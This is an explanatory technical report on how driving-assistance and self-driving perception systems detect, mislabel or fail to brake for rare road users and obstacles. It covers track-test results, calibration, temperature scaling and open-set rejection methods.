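A detector's training data can also include a class but have too few examples of it to be useful. The nuScenes dataset has labels for 23 classes, but its standard detection benchmark scores only 10. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, trained and tested detectors on 18 classes, including "personal mobility", meant for small vehicles such as scooters. A well-known lidar detector had an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 for this class, and a detector that combined lidar with cameras reached 4.1. Both scored above 80 for adults.

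Lidar measures position well, but its outlines are so sparse that even people struggle to pick out a pushchair. Ma and colleagues therefore combined a lidar detector with a camera detector trained on more varied images. Their software projects each lidar box into the camera image and checks for an overlapping camera box. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the software keeps the lidar position and the camera label. This raised the score for personal mobility to 42.3, compared with 89.2 for adults.

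All of that improvement was within 30 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.2 seconds. Beyond 30 metres, the score for personal mobility was still zero, while adults scored 63.9. The class is so rare that the distant group may contain only a few examples, but there is no sign in these results that the method works at longer range.

When detectors got a rare class wrong, they most often labelled the object as a related, more common class. They tended to label emergency vehicles as cars and police officers as adults. In an example from *FOMO-3D* (2026), a lidar detector labelled an emergency vehicle "car". A camera model labelled it correctly, but the system that combined the two did not keep the correct label.

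Ma and colleagues argue that such confusions are better than missing the object, and propose a score that does not penalise them, which raises the result for construction workers from 63.9 to 73.5. The argument applies only partly to e-scooter riders. Mistaking a construction worker for another adult on foot hardly changes the forecast of their movement, whereas mistaking a rider for a walker can shift it by 8 metres in two seconds. A score that does not penalise this second error would therefore hide a danger.

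There is much less evidence on powered wheelchairs, cargo bikes and delivery robots. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) warned that a self-driving car might fail to recognise wheelchair users as objects to avoid, or misjudge their speed and path, if its training and testing left them out, but it did not measure this. Most suitable data come from other settings. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes more than 17,000 images, all taken indoors, of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. A detector that does well indoors could still fail outdoors, for example in the rain.

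### How engineers add a class

In open-world detection research, detectors learn new classes in a repeating cycle, which *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) describes formally. The detector labels objects outside its known classes "unknown". An annotator, usually a person, names the ones that matter. The detector then learns the new classes without retraining on all the old data, and must keep its performance on the old classes.

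E-scooters can break this loop at the start, because a detector that labels their riders "person" never sends them to the annotator as unknown. *REAL-OW* (2026), a method tested on everyday photographs, measures this kind of failure by reporting confusions between known and unknown classes separately from the share of unknown objects found. For detectors in cars, one easy way to find possible mislabelled riders might be to search recordings for "pedestrians" travelling at 20 km/h.

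Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2022), in *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation*, tried to automate the whole loop, including the labels. Their network assigns a class to every pixel of a street image. To imitate a new kind of object, they left a class such as buses out of its training. The method then has four steps:

1. A second model estimates how accurately the network has outlined and labelled each region, using clues such as uncertainty, size and shape. It marks regions with a low estimate as suspicious.
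2. An image classifier converts a crop of each suspicious object into numerical features, and a clustering algorithm groups the crops that look alike.
3. The largest group becomes a new class without a name, and its pixels become training labels.
4. The network trains on these labels together with some of its old training data. A penalty discourages it from changing its answers for the old classes.

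The method often needed fewer than 100 new images. The table compares its overlap scores to those of a network trained on human labels for every class, including the one left out.

| Class left out | Overlap, automatic labels | Overlap, human labels | Share of the class's pixels found automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 72.9% | 53.7% |
| Buses | 44.7% | 76.7% | 66.2% |
| Guardrails | 46.1% | 74.6% | 52.1% |

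These results are respectable for a method that had no predefined class for buses, but a car that misses nearly half the pixels showing people is not safe. The test was also easier than a real encounter with a new vehicle, because the classifier used for the clustering had been trained on ImageNet, a large image collection that includes several kinds of bus.

In the experiment with people, the network had often classified them as whatever was behind them, such as the road. The first step missed these errors because the second model did not flag those regions as suspicious. Retraining on the automatic labels would then have taught the network to keep classifying these people as road. Uhlemeyer and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the labels for all known classes when they retrained the network.

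Their results also show that one metric is not enough to check performance on the old classes. In an experiment that left out people, buses and cars together, the average overlap for the old classes rose slightly after retraining, from 57.0% to 57.5%, but the share of their pixels that the network found fell from 80.9% to 65.8%. The overlap score did not fall because the network also made fewer false detections. The authors advise against modifying a safety-related network without supervision, because they cannot rule out large drops in performance.

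### Keeping the old classes

Adding a class is expensive even with human labels, because engineers would normally label the new class in all the old recordings, label the old classes in the new recordings, and retrain on everything. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (Schischka, Gosala and colleagues, 2026) uses e-scooters as its example of a class that developers may need to add, and calls this procedure economically prohibitive.

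The shortcut of continuing to train a network on examples of the new class alone can ruin its performance on the classes it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Schischka and colleagues tried this shortcut on a network that forecasts motion directly from camera images, adding seven classes one at a time, from cars and pedestrians to buses. By the end, its forecasting score for both cars and pedestrians was zero.

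The team's own method, OMEN, uses the previous version of the network to label the old classes in the new recordings. A vision-language model, which can find objects from a written description, helps filter out false labels. OMEN also keeps 30 old recordings and mixes them into the training data.

| Forecasting score (0 to 100) | Cars | Pedestrians | Average of all seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
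| Training on all classes at once | 32.8 | 25.7 | 19.9 |
| New class only, at each step | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| OMEN | 30.0 | 15.8 | 15.6 |

OMEN had less data, at most 300 recordings per class compared with 700 in total, which explains part of the remaining gap. Its score for cars was about one point higher at the end than after the first step. In simulated near-collisions, a planner built with OMEN crashed slightly less often than one trained on all classes at once. The lower score for pedestrians, though, would be a serious drawback of adding buses.

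E-scooters pose a further problem that this experiment did not include. Its new classes had no labels in the earlier steps, but many e-scooter riders are already labeled "person" or "pedestrian". If the old network labels the new recordings, it will mark riders as pedestrians, and a vision-language model asked to find pedestrians may well do the same. The old recordings may also contain riders with this label. Adding e-scooter riders therefore means splitting an existing class. Engineers would have to find and remove the pedestrian labels on riders in the new recordings and in at least some of the old ones, or the network would learn conflicting labels for the same kind of road user.

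A forecasting model also needs examples of how riders move, particularly just before a crash. In *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Mathew, He and colleagues (2026) describe the data on such moments as underdeveloped. They built a simulator that generates more dangerous versions of a recorded encounter between a car and an e-scooter. Developers can use these versions to test collision avoidance. So far they have demonstrated the simulator on one real encounter.

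None of the e-scooter detection studies connected its detector to a vehicle's brakes. *Machine Learning in Micromobility* (2025), a review of the field, cautions that accurate detection alone does not show that collisions will fall, because safety also depends on delays, false alarms and what happens after a warning. Track tests that put a scooter target in front of a moving car come closer to showing whether collisions will fall.

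## Emergency braking tested on toy cars, scooters, pallets and tyres

In 2023 the reinsurance company Swiss Re and its partners spent eight months on a German test track, driving cars at dummies and obstacles to see whether the cars would brake by themselves. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) reports how the advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in twelve production cars and one prototype performed. All the production cars had cameras, and eleven also had radar. The prototype had only lidar.

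Most of the scenarios used dummy cars, pedestrians and cyclists from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Swiss Re added four targets that Euro NCAP's braking tests lacked at the time: a stack of three pallets, a tyre, an e-scooter and a Bobbycar (a ride-on toy for small children). It chose its scenarios from accident records, based on how frequent and severe such crashes are.

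### How the track test worked

The testers started each scenario at the protocol's lowest speed. If the car braked at all, they repeated the run 10 km/h faster, until the car failed to brake or reached the top speed. For the pallets and the tyre, the speeds ran from 55 to 105 km/h by day and from 45 to 105 km/h at night. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 55 km/h and about 53 metres from 105 km/h, so it must detect the obstacle from farther away at each higher speed to stop in time.

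For scenarios outside existing protocols, the testers first made a slower run to avoid wrecking the car or the equipment. If a car did not react in this run, they marked it as failing the whole scenario. If a car did not react by day, they also marked it as failing the matching night test, without running that test.

Di Lillo and colleagues turned the results into two scores for each scenario. The first estimates the share of collisions that the system would prevent:

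avoidance score = 1 − P(collision with the system) / P(collision without it)

They assume that a car without the system always crashes, so the second probability is 1. The other score estimates how much the system would reduce the power of the impact, so a system gets credit for braking that softens a crash without preventing it. Swiss Re keeps the details of both calculations secret.

### No response to pallets or a tyre

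The table shows daytime results, with speeds weighted by European accident statistics. The middle columns show how many of the twelve production cars scored above zero.

| Target | In Euro NCAP's braking tests then? | Cars that avoided some collisions | Cars that reduced some impacts | Prototype's avoidance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead | yes | 11 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Stationary car | yes | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
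| Adult walking along the lane | yes | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Child emerging from behind an obstacle | yes | 4 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Child emerging from behind a group of people | no | 6 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Cyclist emerging from behind an obstacle | yes | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Three stacked pallets | no | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Tyre | no | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Every production car scored zero on both measures for the pallets and the tyre, by day and at night. (One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this result, but according to the appendix and the conclusion, only the prototype responded.) Speed does not explain the zeros, because the tests with a stationary car also started at 55 km/h and nine of the twelve cars avoided some of those collisions. The best of them scored 0.89 for the stationary car, almost the same as the prototype's score.

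Di Lillo and colleagues include an e-scooter and a Bobbycar toy car in their protocol but publish no separate scores for either. The protocol called for both to cross from behind another vehicle in daylight, the toy car at 5 km/h and the e-scooter at up to 15 km/h. The published results therefore don't show whether a production car brakes for an e-scooter rider.

The prototype scored 0.81 for the tyre at night but 0.19 by day. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness need not make the prototype perform worse, but that does not explain why it performed so much better. Chance is one possible explanation, since the testers made only one valid run at each speed and ended the series after a single miss.

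### Why the cars might not have braked

Di Lillo and colleagues attribute the zeros to the absence of such objects from the tests of Euro NCAP and similar organisations. Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. More cars avoided a child emerging from behind a group of people, which Euro NCAP did not test, than a child emerging from behind an obstacle, which it did. When the car was turning across the path of a pedestrian on the far side of the road, five cars avoided some collisions with a child and three with an adult, though Euro NCAP tested only the adult. With one run per speed, these differences may be noise. But the cars did respond to people in situations that Euro NCAP did not test, and they never responded to the two objects.

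Cars that did not brake for pallets or tyres may have had software with no class for these objects, which treated them as background. The software may instead have detected them, but the manufacturer had limited braking to vehicles and people. Di Lillo and colleagues tested each car as a "black box", so they could observe the brakes but not what the software had detected or whether it had flagged anything as unfamiliar. The manufacturers' training data are not public either, and pallets could appear in thousands of a manufacturer's training images even if Euro NCAP's tests do not include them.

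A manufacturer might have good reasons to limit braking in this way, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for an empty cardboard box may be hit from behind. Di Lillo and colleagues point out that manufacturers design production cars to have few false alarms, that the prototype may not yet have been tuned for this, and that braking readily can't count against a car on a track where every obstacle is real. They did not measure false alarms, so the prototype's 0.93 for pallets shows that a car can stop for them, but not that it can do so without also stopping for harmless things.

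The zero scores also apply only to the speeds in the protocol. A car that braked for pallets in the slow pre-test but not at the lowest protocol speed would still have scored zero. The professional drivers steered away in about 43% of all runs to prevent a high-speed crash, and the researchers calculated the impact speed from the car's motion up to that point. Very late braking might have gone unrecorded in some of those runs.

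Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, funded the study, though the paper states that the company had no part in the design, data collection, analysis or writing. The main finding, that a lidar-only prototype beat cars with cameras and radar, favours the funder's product and deserves independent replication. Funding bias is less of a concern for the production cars' zeros, although they also make the prototype look better. Even if the finding holds, it does not isolate the benefit of lidar, because the prototype also had its own software. Lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it, but the software still determines whether the car brakes.

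### Motorcycles join an American test

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, only recently added motorcycles as a target in its braking tests. From 2013 to 2022, according to IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle FCP 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), the only target was a stationary dummy passenger car, which the test vehicle approached at 12 and 25 mph. By the end of that period, every vehicle tested was earning the top rating.

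IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes two studies that indicate how well this ability carried over to other vehicles. In one, researchers drove five top-rated cars towards 19 vehicles and dummies at 31 to 44 mph. The cars warned of a collision in about nine out of ten runs at the standard dummy car, and did about as well with most of the others, including a real saloon and a pickup. They warned in fewer than eight out of ten runs at a school bus, a fire engine and two kinds of trailer, and in about seven out of ten at two motorcycle dummies.

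The other study compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without automatic braking and collision warnings, using more than 160,000 crashes from 2017 to 2021. Cars with the systems had 53% fewer rear-end crashes into other passenger vehicles and 41% fewer into motorcycles. The systems seem to have prevented many motorcycle crashes before IIHS tested them with motorcycles, though they worked better for passenger vehicles, which it did test.

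IIHS then introduced a harder test, run at 31, 37 and 43 mph, with a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a real semitrailer. Two-thirds of the points are for slowing down and one-third for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact. The semitrailer counts only towards the warning score, because the driver steers away from it.

IIHS (2024) published the first results, for ten small SUVs. The Subaru Forester, the only one rated good, avoided the motorcycle at 31 and 37 mph. At 43 mph, it slowed by an average of 30 mph before hitting the motorcycle. The Chevrolet Equinox, rated poor, barely slowed for the motorcycle.

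IIHS reported a second round of tests ten months later in *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The overall results were much better, but the motorcycle was still the most common problem for vehicles with lower ratings. Every vehicle rated acceptable hit it in the 43 mph test, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. Those rated poor all hit it even in the 31 mph test when it was in the centre of the lane.

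IIHS gave totals for whole model years in March (IIHS, 2026) and added the first ratings of cargo vans and heavy work pickups in October (IIHS, 2026).

| Results | Vehicles rated | Good or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, small SUVs | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| February 2025, various types | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| All of model year 2025 | 85 | over 70% |
| Model year 2026, up to March 2026 | not stated | over 77% |
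| October 2026, cargo vans and work pickups | 11 | 2 (18%) |

### Did manufacturers build to the test?

The rise from 30% to 73% is weak evidence that any particular car improved, because the two rounds covered different vehicles. The first included only small SUVs, while the second included luxury cars, large SUVs and a pickup. Only the Forester was tested in both, and it was rated good both times.

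Comparisons of the same model over time are more informative, and two models improved, at least on the test. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the Mazda CX-5's rating rose from poor for the 2025 version to good after a redesign for 2026. The Hyundai Tucson was rated marginal in the first round, but by March 2026 it had won an award that requires at least an acceptable rating in this test.

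The results for vans and work pickups also fit the idea that manufacturers respond to ratings. IIHS had not rated such vehicles for crash avoidance before, and several of them neither warned nor slowed in most of the motorcycle runs. But they also differ from passenger cars in other ways. Two of the eleven had no automatic braking, and many US safety standards for passenger cars do not apply to larger commercial vehicles.

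These results don't show how much of the improvement the test caused. Cameras and software were getting better anyway, and US regulators had already announced that new passenger vehicles must have automatic braking by 2029. The ratings also combine warnings and braking for different targets, so a vehicle can earn a better rating without improving equally on motorcycles. In April 2025, IIHS changed how the test vehicle approaches the target, which slightly complicates comparisons with the first two rounds.

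It is also unclear whether the improvement on the dummy motorcycle carries over to real ones. A manufacturer might raise its rating by tuning its software to the dummy's shape and radar reflection, or by collecting more recordings of real motorcycles. Crash records for the newer cars could help distinguish the two, but the crashes in IIHS's 2023 study ended in 2021. Testing the cars on targets that IIHS had not announced in advance would also help.

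Even if the improvement is real, it concerns motorcycles, which engineers already knew about. The COCO image collection had a motorcycle class in 2014. The ratings suggest that manufacturers can improve how their cars respond to a kind of road user once someone tests for it, but not that the same cars would respond better to a pallet.

### What the European tests have added

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, uses five kinds of dummy: a car, an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. It still doesn't include pallets, tyres or ride-on toys. Euro NCAP issued a revised version in July 2026.

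The 2025 version makes it harder for manufacturers to prepare for a few exact tests. For each scenario, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform across a grid of speeds and impact positions. Euro NCAP then randomly picks points for a laboratory to check, usually three to five from the main part of the grid and two from its edges. The tests may also vary, for example by having a pedestrian walk slightly faster or approach at a different angle. A system tuned to one speed and one angle would probably do badly, but the laboratory still uses the same five dummies.

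The protocol gives e-scooters as an example of a "different collision partner type" in the cyclist scenarios. The manufacturer can earn points by showing, with data from real-world driving, that its system works for e-scooters. The protocol has no track test to verify this.

Few points depend on it. The protocol divides the points for such variations equally among all those that apply to a scenario. Across the cyclist scenarios, the share for a different type of road user comes to

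0.25/7 + 0.25/9 + 0.5/10 ≈ 0.11 points

out of 60 for the whole protocol. A manufacturer whose cars ignored e-scooters entirely would lose at most about 0.2% of the available points.

Unlike the Swiss Re campaign, Euro NCAP addresses unnecessary braking. If the system slows a car travelling at 40 km/h or more by over 35 km/h in a test, the manufacturer must submit evidence that the system rarely brakes for no reason in normal driving. Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios in which the car should not brake. A test with pallets and tyres would need a similar check, using objects that a car can safely drive over.

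## Why classifiers are confident about things they have never seen

Track tests such as Swiss Re's do not show whether a car's software gave an obstacle a known label with high confidence. A classifier's confidence is often lower for something new, but the way classifiers calculate confidence does not guarantee this.

### Confidence compares the known classes with one another

Softmax divides the exponential of each class's raw score by the sum of the exponentials for all the known classes. Suppose a classifier that knows pedestrians, cyclists and cars gives a delivery robot scores of 2, 0 and 0. Its confidence in "pedestrian" is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. With scores three times as large (6, 0 and 0), that confidence would be 99.5%.

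Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. Subtracting 10 from all three original scores gives −8, −10 and −10, and the confidence is still 79%, even if scores this low mean the robot matches every class poorly. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) therefore describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It indicates which known class fits an input best, but not whether any of them fits well.

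Training tends to widen the gaps between a classifier's class scores. The usual training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The penalty falls from 0.24 when p is 79% to 0.005 when p is 99.5%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the classifier gets every label right. This penalty does not discourage wide gaps on objects that are absent from the training data.

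### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network can reach any level of confidence short of 100% on inputs far enough from its training data. These networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps:

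1. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, every class score is a linear function of the input. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one set of linear functions in each.
2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there.
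3. In that region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k contains the slopes for that class and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead, and its lead keeps growing with α.
4. Softmax converts this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

If the constants are zero, tripling α triples every score, which is the change from 79% to 99.5% in the robot example.

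The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Otherwise, two classes could stay tied for the highest score however far the input was from the training data, and neither would approach 100% confidence. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. They also proved that radial basis function networks, which are a different type, give all classes almost equal confidence far from the training data. The problem therefore comes from the network's design, and not every classifier has it.

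The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so α cannot grow without limit. To see whether the effect still matters, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the resulting images had pixels outside the valid range. After the researchers moved those pixels back into range, each of the four networks they tested was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

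The theorem is less informative about objects on a street. It applies to inputs that are numerically far from the training images, but a photograph of a ladder has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a car. The theorem also does not cover unfamiliar road users who resemble familiar ones, such as e-scooter riders.

The difference matters because a network taught to be unsure about noise can still be confident about unknown objects that resemble its known classes. In another experiment, they retrained the network that classifies animals and vehicles to spread its confidence evenly over its ten classes when given noise. Its average confidence dropped from 80% to 26% on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of 100 other kinds of objects, which look more like its training images.

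### Measuring the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy in one number. The calculation groups a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number. In the invented example below, a classifier first labels 100 known objects. It then labels 25 more objects that are unknown to it, and necessarily gets them all wrong.

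| Average confidence | Right answers, known objects only | Gap | Right answers, unknown objects included | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 5 points | 11 of 25 (44%) | 16 points |
| 80% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 points | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 points |
| 96% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 4 points | 46 of 60 (77%) | 19 points |

For the known objects, the ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 percentage points, which is good. With the unknown objects, it is about 19 points.

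Published results often leave out this second calculation. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), for example, omits ECE for inputs from unknown classes because such inputs have no correct label. Calibration results reported "under shift" may therefore cover only known classes that look different, such as blurred photographs of cars.

A low ECE also does not mean that confidence is informative. The classifier in the table got 81 of the 100 known objects right. If it had reported 81% confidence for each one, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped find the 19 errors.

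### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide every raw score by the same number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 3, the scores 6, 0 and 0 become 2, 0 and 0, and the confidence falls from 99.5% to 79%. The predicted label does not change, because dividing all the scores by T preserves their order.

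Temperature scaling works well on data that resemble the training data. But the engineers fit T on known classes only, so it corrects for the model's overconfidence about those classes. Suppose T = 2 is right for the known classes and a delivery robot gets scores of 9, 1 and 0. Temperature scaling then reduces the confidence in "pedestrian" from 99.95% to only 97%.

No other temperature would calibrate the model for the robot either. Every label it can give the robot is wrong, so its confidence should be zero, but with three classes the highest probability is always at least one third. The ReLU theorem also still applies after temperature scaling. If the scores grow without limit, dividing them by a fixed T only means that the input must be roughly T times as far away to produce the same confidence.

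### Calibration when conditions change

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. They distorted test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for slight distortions but not for strong ones. On altered ad-click data, it produced worse probabilities than no adjustment. They also gave unfamiliar inputs to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods produced confident answers.

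Deep ensembles did best overall. To build one, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose that three networks examine the delivery robot:

| Network | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Second | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 34% | 26% |

Each network is fairly confident, but averaging their conflicting predictions lowers the ensemble's confidence to 40%. Averaging helps only when the networks disagree. If all three labelled an e-scooter rider "pedestrian" with 95% confidence, the average would also be 95%. Ensembles also need more computing power, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks provided most of the benefit of fifty.

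Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Under these changes, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, whatever the calibration method. Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, also improved calibration. Ensembles of networks that started from a foundation model were the best calibrated.

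Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single networks under changed conditions by adding pictures of textures to the examples used for calibration, which increased their number by about 10%. This helped even when the task was to interpret medical scans, which are unrelated to the texture pictures. In ensembles, however, it often made calibration worse. Gains under changed conditions also often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so engineers may have to choose which matters more.

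The evidence on temperature scaling remains discouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such adjustments helped recent models when images were mildly corrupted but could worsen their calibration under severe changes. The recent models still had lower errors after adjustment than older ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, researchers fitted the temperature on clear images and tested it on cloudy ones. The ECE barely changed, from 40.0 to 40.3 percentage points, and ensembles removed only part of the error.

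*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a way to set the temperature during use, without labels, by matching one model's confidence to that of a reference model. The reference model itself tends to be somewhat overconfident.

Most of these newer results concern known classes in unfamiliar conditions. A model that is better calibrated for a new scanner or a cloudy sky may still be just as confident when it mistakes a delivery robot for a pedestrian.

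### Detectors make the same mistake

Like classifiers, object detectors often give unknown objects a known label, even though they can dismiss a region as background. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They took detectors trained on 20 everyday classes and gave them images of other things, such as elephants and clocks. Faster R-CNN wrongly detected a cow with 96% confidence and a horse with 93%, and RetinaNet detected a cow with 77%.

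Faster R-CNN has a "background" class alongside the known ones, but a high background probability does not rule out a known class. Dhamija and colleagues found that the background class can receive a higher probability than the correct class even for a known object, so the software considers the probability of each known class separately.

RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class instead of using softmax, so it could give an elephant a low probability for all 20 classes. It still detected a cow, which suggests that replacing softmax is not enough to prevent confident errors. Each yes-or-no classifier can also be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training examples.

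In 2025, Montoya and colleagues measured how often this error happens, as the share of all unknown objects that a detector finds and labels as a known class. For a version of Faster R-CNN that rejected nothing, the share was 50.0% for near unknowns and 22.6% for far ones in one image collection. For the most remote unknowns, which they tested with detectors trained on driving scenes, it was only about 5%, largely because the detectors failed to find most of these objects.

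The researchers then rejected detections whose softmax confidence fell below a threshold that 95% of detections of known objects passed. The error fell only to 39.6% for near unknowns and 17.6% for far ones, so about four in five of the mislabelled objects still passed. Scores designed for rejection did better, and the best reduced the error to 15.9% for near unknowns and 8.0% for far ones.

A detector's confidence scores don't help with objects it draws no box around. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the known classes of a driving dataset and tested it on three collections of images with unknown objects on or near roads. The detector drew a box, with any label, around 25.5% of the unknown objects in one collection, 28.7% in another and 60.9% in the third.

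### When confidence is still useful

Confidence can serve as a novelty score even when it is inaccurate. If a classifier gave every known object 99% and every unknown object 80%, the 80% would be far too high as a probability, but a threshold of 90% would separate the two groups perfectly. Confidence only needs to rank known objects above unknown ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

Hein and colleagues tested the ranking on ordinary networks, without the extra training on noise. The last column shows how many unknown images passed a threshold that 95% of known images passed.

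| Known classes | Unknown images | Average confidence: known | Average confidence: unknown | AUROC | Unknown images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 99% | 65% | 97% | 12% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 99% | 82% | 88% | 37% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 98% | 73% | 94% | 35% |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 95% | 80% | 85% | 78% |
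| Animals and vehicles | 100 other kinds of objects | 95% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

Average confidence was lower for the unknown images in every row, and the ranking was always much better than guessing. The ranking was best when a network trained on digits was shown clothing, and clearly worse when it was shown letters, which look more like digits. But unknown images that looked less like the training images were not always easier to detect. The network trained on animals and vehicles let through 78% of the house numbers and a slightly smaller share of other objects.

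The ranking can also change from one set of images to another. In Montoya and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence from the RT-DETR detector had an AUROC of 94.2% for near unknowns in one image collection but only 62.7% in a second. The share of incorrect detections that passed the threshold was 21.7% in the first collection and 79.0% in the second. An engineer who had tested the detector only on the first collection would have badly overestimated how well confidence works as a warning.

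A stronger model can make confident errors on near unknowns more often. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 others. Of the unknown aircraft that each classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, its rejection threshold still let through 48% with ResNet50, an older image network, and 87% with DINOv2, a newer foundation model. Yet DINOv2 was much better at the known aircraft, correctly labelling and accepting 50% of them, compared with 10% for ResNet50.

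This is consistent with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that foundation models, including DINOv2, improve calibration, because the researchers tested the models on known classes. Better features can help a model recognise a familiar aircraft in new conditions, but they can also make it more confident that a similar but unknown aircraft is the familiar one.

Chen and colleagues deliberately made their measure harsh by counting only unknown inputs that already receive high confidence. In a similar test on birds, 44% of these high-confidence unknowns went undetected, compared with 16% of all unknown birds. A confidence threshold can therefore detect many unknown objects while missing the ones that look most like a known class. High confidence is weak evidence that an object is familiar, though low confidence may still be a good reason for a car to slow down. Ferreira and colleagues advise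 against using a network's raw output scores to detect its failures.

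## Methods that let a classifier reject an unknown class

A confidence threshold cannot reject an e-scooter rider whom the classifier labels "pedestrian" with 99% confidence. Researchers have therefore developed other scores for whether an input belongs to any known class, and ways to train a classifier to reject inputs that do not.

### Open-space risk

In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the name open-space risk to the danger of assigning known labels to inputs unlike any training example. Mahdavi and Carvalho give their definition for a known class k:

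R_O(f) = ∫_O f_k(x) dx / ∫_{S_k} f_k(x) dx

In the simplest case, f_k(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts input x as class k and 0 otherwise. O is the open space, far from any training example, and S_k covers O and the space around the training examples of class k. Suppose a classifier accepts inputs as "pedestrian" throughout a region of 50 units, of which 10 are close to training pictures of pedestrians and 40 are in open space. The open-space risk is 40/50, or 80%. Shrinking the region to 12 units, including the same 10, would lower the risk to 2/12, or 17%.

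Too small a region would exclude real pedestrians in unusual poses, so Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising R_O(f) + λR_ε(f), where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight.

Their first method, the 1-vs-set machine, starts from a linear classifier, which accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. The method adds a second, parallel boundary and accepts only inputs between the two. The space between them still extends without limit in other directions, so the method reduces open-space risk but does not bound it.

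*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of rejection methods, defines the risk with probabilities instead of volumes. If a system accepts 95% of known inputs and 30% of unknown ones, its risk is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95), or 24%. This version is easier to measure in a test, but it depends on which unknown objects appear, which engineers do not know in advance.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, was the first open-set method for deep networks. It adds an "unknown" class without any examples of unknown objects:

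1. For each known class, average the raw scores of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. This gives a typical set of scores for the class.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
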